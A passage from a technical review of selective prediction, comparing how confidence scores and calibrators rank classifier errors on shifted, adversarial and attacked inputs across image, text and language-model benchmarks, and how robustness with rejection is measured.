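The Δ scores need labelled examples on which the classifier has made errors, whereas the logit margin needs no data. For CLIP on ordinary ImageNet, Heng and Soh varied the share of the labelled training set they used. With 0.1% of it, about one image per class, Δ-KNN plus the logit margin had an AURC of 0.0481, almost the same as the logit margin alone (0.0483). The combination's AURC fell to 0.0417 with 10% of the set and 0.0398 with all of it. Δ-MDS needs more data to estimate its class averages, and with 1% of the labels its combination with the logit margin had an AURC of 0.105, about twice that of the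 margin alone.

### The untuned baseline and the independent evidence

Neither study tunes the temperature of the softmax baseline. This matters most for the logit margin, because softmax response approaches the margin's ranking as the temperature falls, so tuning might recover much of the margin's advantage. Cattelan and Silva tuned logit-based scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers. One simple correction reduced normalised AURC by up to 62% with no more than one labelled example per class, and they report that the methods that helped on ordinary images also helped under shift.

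The baseline may be especially weak for CLIP, where the new scores show their largest gains. CLIP's logits are dot products between image and text features, normally multiplied by a large learned factor. Without that factor, softmax response would behave as if the temperature were very high. Softmax response and the maximum logit both score 0.542 on ordinary ImageNet, which would be consistent with the factor having been omitted but does not establish it.

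Other researchers have at least reproduced the logit margin's advantage over softmax response. For EVA on ordinary ImageNet, Liang and colleagues report AURCs of 0.0338 for softmax response and 0.0239 for the margin, and Heng and Soh obtained 0.0332 and 0.0233. Both teams also found that the margin does slightly worse than softmax response on Amazon reviews. The figures for the Δ scores come from their inventors, and most of the tests use variants of ImageNet with the same classes, so they provide less evidence of generality than the number of datasets suggests. An operator with labelled examples could reasonably try a Δ score combined with the logit margin, but should first compare it with a tuned softmax response at a frozen threshold.

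## One comparison across all three settings: text classifiers

The image benchmarks described so far compare abstention methods on ordinary and shifted inputs. Varshney and colleagues add adversarial test sets and run the same methods on text classifiers in all three settings. They conclude that no method consistently and considerably beats softmax response. Their tables support this, but on some of their test sets softmax response appears to rank errors no better than chance.

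### Seventeen datasets and one model

Every classifier in the study is a fine-tuned version of BERT-base, a pretrained language model. The tasks are language inference (whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither), duplicate detection (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and question answering.

| Task | Training set | Shifted test sets | Adversarial test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
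| Language inference | SNLI, MNLI or DNLI | The other two | HANS, Breaking NLI, NLI-Diagnostics, Stress Test |
| Duplicate detection | QQP (questions from the website Quora) or MRPC | The other one | PAWS-QQP, PAWS-Wiki |
| Question answering | SQuAD | NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions | Not named |

The named datasets already add up to 17, but the question answering results also include an adversarial column, and it is unclear which test set the column is based on.

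Varshney and colleagues compare softmax response with Monte Carlo dropout, label smoothing and three calibrators. Label smoothing trains the network on slightly softened labels, which discourages probabilities close to 1. Two of the calibrators are random forests that use the softmax outputs, the text lengths and, for sentence pairs, the predicted label. One forest learns from right-or-wrong labels, and the other from a graded target, which is $0.5 + p/2$ for a correct prediction with softmax response $p$ and $0.5 - p/2$ for a wrong one. The third calibrator is another BERT-base that takes the whole text as input. All three calibrators learn only from in-distribution examples.

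The table gives AURC in percent, where lower is better. Dropout uses 30 passes.

| Training set and setting | Softmax response | Dropout | Label smoothing | Forest, right or wrong | Forest, graded | BERT calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, in-distribution | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 4.21 |
| QQP, shifted | 31.72 | 23.61 | 27.92 | 31.09 | 28.53 | 38.25 |
| QQP, adversarial | 60.9 | 62.52 | 61.92 | 61.22 | 60.68 | 60.25 |
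| MRPC, in-distribution | 6.13 | 5.35 | 6.08 | 6.17 | 6.52 | 13.35 |
| MRPC, shifted | 40.46 | 38.21 | 39.05 | 39.82 | 39.99 | 39.75 |
| MRPC, adversarial | 63.88 | 65.62 | 64.99 | 64.99 | 65.13 | 64.22 |
| SNLI, in-distribution | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.7 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 7.02 |
| SNLI, shifted | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.42 | 22.47 | 23.12 | 34.74 |
| SNLI, adversarial | 32.4 | 32.47 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 33.95 | 40.68 |
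| MNLI, in-distribution | 5.47 | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.16 | 5.28 | 13.51 |
| MNLI, shifted | 16.48 | 16.18 | 16.94 | 14.16 | 14.84 | 26.12 |
| MNLI, adversarial | 28.39 | 29.18 | 28.55 | 29.57 | 29.67 | 35.79 |
| DNLI, in-distribution | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 | 3.9 | 5.46 |
| DNLI, shifted | 53.59 | 53.67 | 53.04 | 52.35 | 53.08 | 53.58 |
| DNLI, adversarial | 51.85 | 53.24 | 53.67 | 52.91 | 52.83 | 58.13 |
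| SQuAD, in-distribution | 6.71 | 6.00 | – | 6.15 | 6.25 | 14.72 |
| SQuAD, shifted | 46.73 | 44.35 | – | 45.93 | 45.94 | 60.31 |
| SQuAD, adversarial | 33.69 | 33.05 | – | 33.27 | 33.18 | 47.87 |

### Which claims the table supports

The table contains 29 comparisons with softmax response in each setting. The alternative has the lower AURC in 19 of them on in-distribution data, in 22 under shift and in only 6 on the adversarial sets. The 6 exceptions, all slightly better than softmax response, are dropout and both forests on question answering, label smoothing on SNLI, and two calibrators on QQP. Varshney and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that all approaches degrade selective prediction in the adversarial setting. The published version has "most" instead of "all" in its introduction, but still has "all" in its results section.

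Averaged over the training sets, dropout, label smoothing and the two forests each raise the adversarial AURC by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and the BERT calibrator raises it by 6. The largest single improvement is 0.7 points. Someone who expects adversarial text therefore has no reason to use any of these methods, but the study doesn't establish that each of them does harm.

It also reports no repeated training runs and no confidence intervals. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned BERT-base ten times on each of six language tasks and found that every technique's results varied considerably between runs. A difference of 0.07 points, such as the one between dropout and softmax response on SNLI's adversarial sets, could easily change sign with another random seed. Gu and Hopkins tested only in-distribution data,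 where dropout still beat softmax response on several tasks. Varshney and colleagues also find that dropout does better in-distribution, on all six training sets.

Under shift, the summary understates some improvements. Varshney and colleagues call the improvement negligible, at 0.08 points. Dropout with 30 passes worsens the average for the three inference classifiers by the same 0.08 points. But the right-or-wrong forest lowers the MNLI classifier's AURC from 16.48 to 14.16, and dropout lowers the QQP classifier's by 8 points. The QQP result comes from a single test set, MRPC, because duplicate detection has only one shifted set for each classifier.

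With the DNLI classifier, a calibrator loses its advantage on adversarial inputs. On the classifier's own test data, 94% of its "entailment" predictions and 91% of its "contradiction" predictions are correct, but only 76% of its "neutral" ones are. A forest that receives the predicted label can learn to assign lower confidence to "neutral" predictions, and it almost halves the AURC on this data. On the adversarial sets, the same forest does worse than softmax response, presumably because the errors there fall on other labels.

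Averages over dissimilar test sets also hide differences between them. In the companion paper *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2020) list results for the three parts of the Stress Test separately for the SNLI classifier. Softmax response has an AURC of 47.87 on Competence, 26.49 on Distraction and 20.34 on Noise. They count these sets as out-of-domain in that paper and as adversarial in the benchmark, so the line between the two settings is partly a matter of choice.

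### Whether the ranking beats chance

A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the classifier's error rate, so an adversarial AURC of 60.9 could be good or useless depending on that rate. Varshney and colleagues don't report error rates, but other studies have tested similar classifiers on the same data.

*PAWS* (2019), which introduced the two adversarial sets for duplicate detection, reports that BERT-base trained on QQP classifies only 33.5% of the PAWS-QQP pairs correctly. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) reports 32.9%. For PAWS-Wiki, the best available figure comes from *GAPX* (2022), where BERT-base trained on 10,000 QQP pairs reached 50.5%. The two error rates, 66.5% and 49.5%, average 58%. At that error rate, a random ranking would score about 58 and a perfect one about 22, so softmax response, at 60.9, is slightly worse than chance.

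The estimate is rough, since the benchmark's own classifier may have made more errors on PAWS-Wiki than the one in *GAPX*. Such models err by calling too many pairs paraphrases. If this one had called every pair a paraphrase, its average error would have been about 62%, and softmax response would have been slightly better than chance. Either way, softmax response gives almost no information about which predictions are wrong. The other methods score between 60.25 and 62.52, so all the rankings compared in the adversarial column for QQP are close to useless.

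The companion paper allows a similar check under ordinary shift because it gives each calibrator's gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain. When the MRPC classifier is tested on QQP, the right-or-wrong forest lowers the AURC by 0.64 points, or 2.0% of the reduction a perfect ranking would achieve. A perfect ranking would therefore lower the AURC by about 32 points, to about 8.4, which implies an error rate of about 38% by the formula for a perfect AURC. The same calculation gives plausible error rates for SNLI and MRPC on their own test data. The next table collects these estimates, using the accuracy in *PAWS* for QQP and the accuracies of a similar model in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* for the question sets.

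| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate, also the random AURC | Perfect AURC | Softmax response | Normalised AURC (0 perfect, 1 random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | QQP | 9.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| MRPC | MRPC | 16 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| SQuAD | Five other question sets | 61 | 26 | 46.7 | 0.6 |
| MRPC | QQP | 38 | 8.4 | 40.5 | 1.1 |
| QQP | PAWS | 58 | 22 | 60.9 | 1.1 |

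Softmax response keeps part of its value when a question-answering model is tested on new kinds of question, but it loses all of it in duplicate detection after an ordinary change of data source. Raw AURC, where lower is better, gives the opposite impression because it is 40.5 for duplicate detection and 46.7 for question answering.

### Why PAWS defeats the confidence score, and dropout with it

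The sentence pairs in PAWS share nearly all their words. For many of them, a program swapped words within a sentence and kept only results that a language model rated as natural. Annotators then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Because word swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases, the Wikipedia part also includes paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back.

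Models trained on ordinary sentence pairs tend to label any pair with high word overlap a paraphrase. On QQP this is usually correct, and a model can reasonably abstain on pairs with moderate overlap. On PAWS all pairs have high overlap, so a confidence score that depends on overlap does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In the Wikipedia part, such a score could even rank wrong answers above right ones, because swapped sentences keep exactly the same words, while a back-translation may change a few.

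Varshney and colleagues attribute dropout's failure to the poor accuracy of the individual passes, which makes their combination even less accurate. For example, suppose three passes err independently and the majority decides between two classes. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if each pass is wrong 10% of the time, but 64.8% of the time if each is wrong 60% of the time. Real dropout passes share most of their weights, so their errors are correlated, and combining them helps less in the first case and hurts less in the second.

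The explanation fits duplicate detection, where the error rate on PAWS is above one half and dropout adds 1.6 to 1.7 points to the AURC. It fits question answering less well, because the error rate under shift is also above one half there, but dropout lowers the AURC by more than two points. A question has many possible wrong answers, so dropout passes that are wrong may give different answers, and averaging them then lowers the confidence of the prediction.

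Better training helps far more than abstention on these inputs. In *PAWS*, adding PAWS-QQP training pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 33.5% to 85.0% and left its accuracy on QQP at 90.5%. The method in *GAPX* uses no PAWS pairs. It trains one model on paraphrases and another on non-paraphrases, and relies less on the non-paraphrase model when a pair looks unlike the training data. In the test with 10,000 QQP training pairs, this method raised accuracy on PAWS from 50.5% to 69.5%.

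PAWS, HANS and the other adversarial sets are fixed, so the study's results don't show how often an adaptive attacker could succeed. An attacker who can query the system would search for sentences that it gets wrong with a score above the threshold, and could repeat the search whenever the abstention rule changes.

### A calibrator that has seen a second source

Kamath, Jia and Liang reached a more favourable result for calibrators in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They also trained BERT-base on SQuAD, but they changed two things. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from a source unknown to the system. They also trained their calibrator, a random forest, on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third source. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the third source and the unknown one from five datasets.

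| Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and a known second source | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of 30 dropout passes | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout features and a known second source | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |
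| Perfect ranking | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The mixture matters because the same softmax response corresponds to different accuracy on the two halves. At a value of 0.6, the model is right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other questions, so a single threshold makes the system answer too many unfamiliar questions. A calibrator can correct this if its inputs indicate which half a question came from. Passage length does so to some extent. Without it, the calibrator's AURC rises from 18.47 to 19.79, which is worse than that of the calibrator trained only on SQuAD.

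When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone or on unfamiliar questions alone, the calibrator's advantage over softmax response was close to zero. If a score is too high by a similar amount for every input, the order of the inputs hardly changes. Varshney and colleagues test each shifted source by itself, which gives a calibrator little to correct, so the two studies are compatible. The benchmark measures ranking within one source, while a deployed system usually receives a mixture of sources.

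The better calibrator improves on softmax response by 2.07 points. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD achieves 1.27 of those points, and adding a second source contributes the other 0.80. The benefit depends on which source is added. TriviaQA questions help with SearchQA, and the reverse, since both use snippets from the web. No source helps much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. If an operator has 2,000 questions from the source the system will face, training the answering model on them and using softmax response (16.35) works better than using them to train a calibrator (17.87).

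Scoring also counts some acceptable answers as errors. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors on TriviaQA by a system whose calibrator had been trained on NewsQA data. In 62% of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different span of text from the reference answer. AURC gives the most weight to confident errors like these.

Mixing unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones also affects models that answer questions about pictures. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning From Your Peers* (2023) reports that, when only 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, a model that used softmax confidence to decide when to answer could answer fewer than 5% of questions at a 1% error rate. With a learned selector, which needed no extra labels or held-out data, it answered 25.4%.

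### Larger language models

Recent studies of generative language models have to replace softmax response, because each word in an answer has its own probability. The usual baseline is the likelihood of the whole answer, either summed or averaged over its words. Shift is also harder to define, because a general model's training data may already include questions like those in the test. The best available comparison is between easier and harder question sets.

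*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests self-verification as the alternative, with the same model assessing its own answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, replacing average likelihood with self-verification cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% and raised coverage at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions, the error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summed likelihood reached 37.5%. TruthfulQA is the closest of these sets to PAWS and HANS, and there again a simple score beat one that takes more computation. However, the two likelihoods may favour different answers, so part of the difference may come from the accuracy of the answers rather than from how well the scores rank them.

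*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tests semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives these values of excess AURC for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedicine) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.194 | 0.244 | 0.225 |
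| Semantic entropy | 0.045 | 0.163 | 0.210 |

Semantic entropy performs best in every setting, but its advantage almost disappears on the medical questions. Excess AURC also depends on the error rate, so the columns do not measure exactly how much the ranking itself worsened.

A score can also rank best on some datasets and worst on another. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its new signal had the lowest AURC on two sets of questions with supporting text and the highest on TriviaQA, whose questions the model had to answer from memory. On the first two sets, the signal's advantage was largest at 50% to 60% coverage and vanished near full coverage.

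In these results, as in the BERT study, a method's advantage on one question set is a poor guide to its advantage on the next. But the gains on favourable sets are much larger than in the BERT study, perhaps because likelihood is a weaker baseline for generated answers than softmax response is for a classifier. The figures for self-verification and semantic entropy come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and may not carry over to the largest current systems. They also describe rankings on separate question sets, whereas *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the source of the questions changes repeatedly and the system must keep its selective risk below a fixed limit after each change.

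Benchmarks of refusal, such as AbstentionBench (2025), test whether a language model declines questions that have no answer, whereas selective prediction requires the model to abstain when its own answer would be wrong. Kamath and colleagues tested how far one ability carries over to the other. Training the answering model on unanswerable questions as well left the AURC of their calibrator almost unchanged, at 18.38 against 18.47. They also tested the reverse by using a confidence threshold to pick out unanswerable questions. The calibrator reached 54.0% accuracy and softmax response 53.1%, while always giving the more common response would have reached 48.9%.

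## Testing against adversarial perturbation

An attacker who tailors input changes to the system under test can degrade its performance more than a fixed test set such as PAWS can. The attacker can target a selective classifier's predicted class, its decision to abstain or the order of its confidence scores, and a system that withstands one of these attacks may fail under another.

### What the attacker wants and what to measure

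A common limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to eight levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A person may hardly notice the difference.

| Attacker's aim | Allowed change | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer that the system accepts | Up to $\varepsilon$ | Share of images for which some allowed change produces an accepted error |
| A correct answer that the system rejects | Several sizes, from barely visible to $\varepsilon$ | Share of images for which some change of each size triggers a rejection |
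| A scrambled confidence ranking | Up to $\varepsilon$, with every predicted class unchanged | AURC and failure AUROC before and after, with coverage and selective risk at a frozen threshold |

Some attackers want a selective classifier to accept a wrong prediction, as a borrower who expects to default would want a lender's system to accept a prediction of repayment. For an attacker trying to disrupt a self-driving car, causing the classifier to reject inputs may be enough. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that a human may need to step in if the car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign.

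Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) argue for the remaining aim in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. They imagine an attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender that approves loans based only on its model's most confident predictions. The lender monitors the model's accuracy for signs of an attack. If the attacker changes only the order of the confidence scores, accuracy stays the same and the lender doesn't notice.

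A test should also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the network, and often computes the perturbations on substitute networks.

### A scrambled ranking with unchanged predictions

Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack that lowers a model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. The attack reduces or drops any change to the input that would alter the predicted class. Because the input doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, very small changes can be enough.

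The damage has an upper limit. In the worst ranking, all errors come first, so the selective risk is 1 until coverage reaches the error rate $e$ and then falls as $e/c$:

$$
\text{AURC}_{\text{worst}} = \int_0^e 1\,dc + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,(1-\ln e).
$$

In the ten-prediction example from the start, moving the three errors to the top of the confidence ranking would raise the AURC from 0.153 to 0.629 and leave accuracy at 70%.

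The next table shows white-box results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. AURC values are multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns follow from each system's error rate.

| System | No attack | Up to 0.01 levels | Up to 0.13 levels | Up to 1.3 levels | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax response | 70 | 86 | 269 | 555 | 240 | 582 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 63 | 69 | 134 | 511 | 222 | 556 |
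| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout passes | 95 | 109 | 343 | 623 | 282 | 640 |
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax response | 69 | 81 | 292 | 553 | 223 | 558 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 73 | 79 | 145 | 570 | 234 | 574 |

Changes of up to 0.13 levels are enough to make the ResNet-50's ranking worse than random. At 1.3 levels, every system in the table is within 10% of the worst possible AURC. The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 still has an accuracy of 77.67% at that level, but almost all of its 20% most confident predictions are wrong.

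The ensemble halves the damage at 0.13 levels but gives little protection at 1.3. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, shows the same pattern. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that it brings no significant gain, which fits the results for the largest change but understates the benefit at 0.13 levels. The training method they tested, AdvProp, was designed to improve recognition, so these results don't show what training for robustness would achieve.

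SelectiveNet does no better. A version with a VGG-16 body, trained on CIFAR-10, had a selective risk of 0.67% at 77.8% coverage. Changes of up to 1.3 levels raised the risk to 7.72% when the attack targeted the selection head, and to 8.29% when it targeted the softmax response. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, so the risk at this coverage cannot exceed 6.46/77.8 ≈ 8.30%. The attack on the softmax response therefore made the system accept almost every misclassified image, even though the system does not use the softmax response to abstain.

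Black-box attacks needed larger changes. With ten ResNet-50s as substitutes, changes of up to 1.3 levels raised EfficientNet-B0's AURC from 69 to 185, and changes of up to 13 levels raised it to 301. Another ResNet-50 was affected more, with its AURC reaching 437 at 1.3 levels, probably because the substitutes shared its architecture.

These results assume a powerful attacker who knows which predictions are wrong, and therefore whether to raise or lower each score. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could replace the true labels with another accurate model's predictions. They add that some attackers would not need labels, for example if they wanted the lender to be confident in every approval. An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so an attacker who has to submit one could not directly use changes of 0.01 or 0.13 levels.

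The AURC also does not show one possible warning sign, because the thresholds for each curve are recomputed on the attacked images. At a fixed threshold, an attack that lowers the scores of most correct predictions would probably reduce coverage sharply, which an operator who monitors coverage as well as accuracy might notice.

### Why the attack has to target the rejector too

An attack that aims only to change the predicted class can stop just past the decision boundary. Predictions there tend to have low confidence, so the system rejects many of them and looks safe. An attacker who knows about the rejection threshold would look for an input that the model misclassifies with confidence above it.

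Chen and colleagues measured the difference on their own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR searches for a small further change to each input that alters the predicted class, and rejects the input if it finds one. The table shows the share of images that CPR classified correctly and for which the attack, limited to eight levels, found no error that CPR accepted. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks on the predicted class. The adaptive attack searches for an input that is misclassified and also passes CPR's check.

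| Dataset | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 71.1% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.5% | 57.2% |

A report based on AutoAttack alone would have overstated the system's robustness by 8 points on SVHN and 4 on CIFAR-10.

A recent benchmark shows how such an attack can also make the ranking look better than it is. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared seven adversarial training methods as selective classifiers, using the same architectures, image augmentations and training budget. Their main tests use AutoAttack. The table covers four methods on CIFAR-10 with a limit of eight levels, averaged over three training runs. EV-AT, their own method, trains the network to output evidence for each class and keep that evidence stable under attack. AUGRC is multiplied by 100. The failure AUROCs are approximate because they are calculated from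 the published accuracies and AUGRCs, using the formula that links the three.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, attacked | Failure AUROC, clean | Failure AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 87% | 98% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 | 81% | 94% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 81% | 93% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 86% | 97% |

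Sournac and colleagues find that some methods gain accuracy under attack while their scores become worse at ranking errors. This is true of TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT compared with standard adversarial training. EV-AT has the best AUGRC, but standard adversarial training ranks errors at least as well, so EV-AT's better AUGRC comes from its accuracy.

Sournac and colleagues also write that confidence stops separating right from wrong predictions under attack. The failure AUROCs do not support this, since every method ranks errors better on attacked images than on clean ones. This is probably because AutoAttack only has to change the predicted class, so the model makes many of the resulting errors with low confidence. In another set of their tests, IKL-AT could answer only 23% of attacked images at a 5% risk. This is partly because its error rate on attacked images was about 45%, so even a perfect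 ranking would have let it answer only 58%.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a much less favourable result with a different attack in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which can keep lowering the probability of the true class after the prediction has changed. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.6% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a softmax threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions, accuracy on the accepted images rose to only 57.2%. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it shows why a high failure AUROC under AutoAttack is weak evidence of safety.

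An adaptive test of the classifier and rejector together should meet these requirements:

- The tester fixes the classifier, score and threshold on clean validation data, and the attacker knows all three.
- Separate attacks look for accepted errors and for rejections of slightly changed inputs.
- Each aim gets several attacks, and an image counts as a failure if any of them succeeds. Chen and colleagues tried three attacks that provoke rejections against two versions of CPR on handwritten digits. One attack left 66% of images intact on the first version, the weakest result of the three, but only 0.4% on the second, the strongest.
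- Some attacks target a related score instead of the one the system uses. The softmax attack on SelectiveNet would otherwise have gone unnoticed.
- The attacks run long enough and from many starting points. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used seven attacks for each type of perturbation, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. They included attacks that don't need gradients.
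- If gradients cannot pass through part of the rejector, the attack replaces that part with an approximation. Otherwise the attack may fail for a technical reason that a better attacker could work around.

Even then, the measured robustness is only an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might find more failures.

### Robust error with rejection

For the aim of getting a wrong answer accepted, the usual measure is the robust error with rejection. Let $f(x)$ be the system's output, with $\bot$ for an abstention, and let $y$ be the true class. Then

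$$
R_{\varepsilon}^{\text{rej}} = \Pr\big[\,f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\ \text{for some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x\,\big].
$$

A system cannot score well by rejecting everything, because rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error. But there is no penalty for rejecting an altered input, however small the alteration, so a system could score well by answering clean images and abstaining on any that an attacker has changed.

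Chen and colleagues tested the method of Stutz and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system rejected only 1.8% of clean digits, and its robust error with rejection was 24.5%. But for 99.3% of digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.02 was enough to trigger a rejection. These are worst-case changes, so random noise of the same size may trigger fewer rejections.

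Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting a barely altered input should be penalized more than rejecting a heavily altered one. A barely altered digit is still easy to read, so the system should be able to classify it, and an abstention wastes a person's time or stops the service. After a large change, the system may be unable to find the right answer, and abstaining may be the best option. Some operators will disagree because they want to inspect any input that shows signs of tampering. Chen and colleagues therefore leave the exact penalty open.

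They do this with a curve. For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the robust error also includes rejections after changes of up to $\alpha\varepsilon$:

$$
R_{\varepsilon}^{\text{rej}}(\alpha) = \Pr\big[\,f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \alpha\varepsilon,\ \text{ or }\ f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\} \text{ for some } x'' \text{ within } \varepsilon\,\big].
$$

At $\alpha=0$, this is the robust error with rejection. At $\alpha=1$, every rejection within the perturbation limit counts as an error, which gives the standard robust error.

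To see how the curve works, take 100 images that a system classifies correctly before the attack, and let the limit be eight levels.

| Images | Smallest change that triggers a rejection | Smallest change that produces an accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| 20 | 6 levels | None within the limit |
| 10 | 1 level | None within the limit |
| 20 | 3 levels | 5 levels |

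The robust error with rejection is 20%. It rises to 30% if rejections after changes of up to two levels also count as errors ($\alpha=0.25$), and to 50% if all rejections do.

An operator can also let the loss for rejecting a changed input fall gradually as the change grows. Suppose that this loss is $1-r/\varepsilon$ for a change of size $r$, and that an accepted error has a loss of 1. The ten images rejected after one level then have a loss of 0.875 each, and the 20 rejected after six levels have a loss of 0.25 each. The average loss, which Chen and colleagues call the total robust loss, is (20 + 8.75 + 5)/100 ≈ 0.34. With this rejection loss, the average equals the area under the curve. Other rejection losses that fall as the change grows give a weighted area, so readers can apply their own rejection loss if a benchmark publishes the whole curve.

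### Two training methods and a later test

Stutz and colleagues tried to make a network unsure about attacked images. Ordinary adversarial training asks for a confident correct answer on every perturbed image, and gives the network no guidance on perturbations larger than those used in training. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. The label's share of the mixture is

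$$
\lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho},
$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. At the training limit, the target gives every class the same probability. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would stay unsure beyond this limit, so that a confidence threshold would reject attacks it had not met in training. They set the threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images. They reported better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger perturbations and other ways of measuring their size.

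The formula also suggests why CCAT might reject barely altered images. With the paper's illustrative value of $\rho=10$, a change one tenth the size of the limit gives $\lambda = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is then about 0.41, even though the image looks almost the same.

Pang and colleagues use the term "true confidence" for the probability that the network assigns to the true class, the same quantity that ConfidNet learns to predict. To estimate it, they train an additional output $A(x)$, between 0 and 1, and multiply it by the softmax response. The ideal $A(x)$ is 1 when the prediction is correct, and otherwise the true class's probability divided by the predicted class's.

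They proved that this product can separate right from wrong predictions. Suppose the softmax response is 0.8 and $A$ is within 0.25 of its ideal value. A cut-off of 0.5 on the product then separates the two cases. If the prediction is right, the ideal $A$ is 1, so the product is at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If it is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.2, so the ideal $A$ is at most 0.25, the actual $A$ is at most 0.5, and the product is at most 0.4.

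The proof depends on $A$ being accurate at the attacked input, which is where an attacker would try to make it inaccurate. At this confidence, the ideal value is 1 for a right answer and at most 0.25 for a wrong one. An output that is always within 0.25 of the ideal separates right answers from wrong ones, so the assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an output.

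Chen and colleagues later used a collection of adaptive attacks to compare both methods with ordinary adversarial training plus a softmax threshold, and with CPR on an adversarially trained network. The thresholds rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. All figures are robust errors, so lower is better. The fourth column also counts rejections after changes of up to 0.8 levels.

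| Method | MNIST, changes up to 0.4 | CIFAR-10, up to 8 levels | CIFAR-10, 8 levels, small rejections count | CIFAR-10, up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, softmax threshold | 100% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| CCAT (Stutz and colleagues) | 24.5% | 72.3% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Rectified confidence (Pang and colleagues) | 100% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 88.7% |
| CPR (Chen and colleagues) | 9.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

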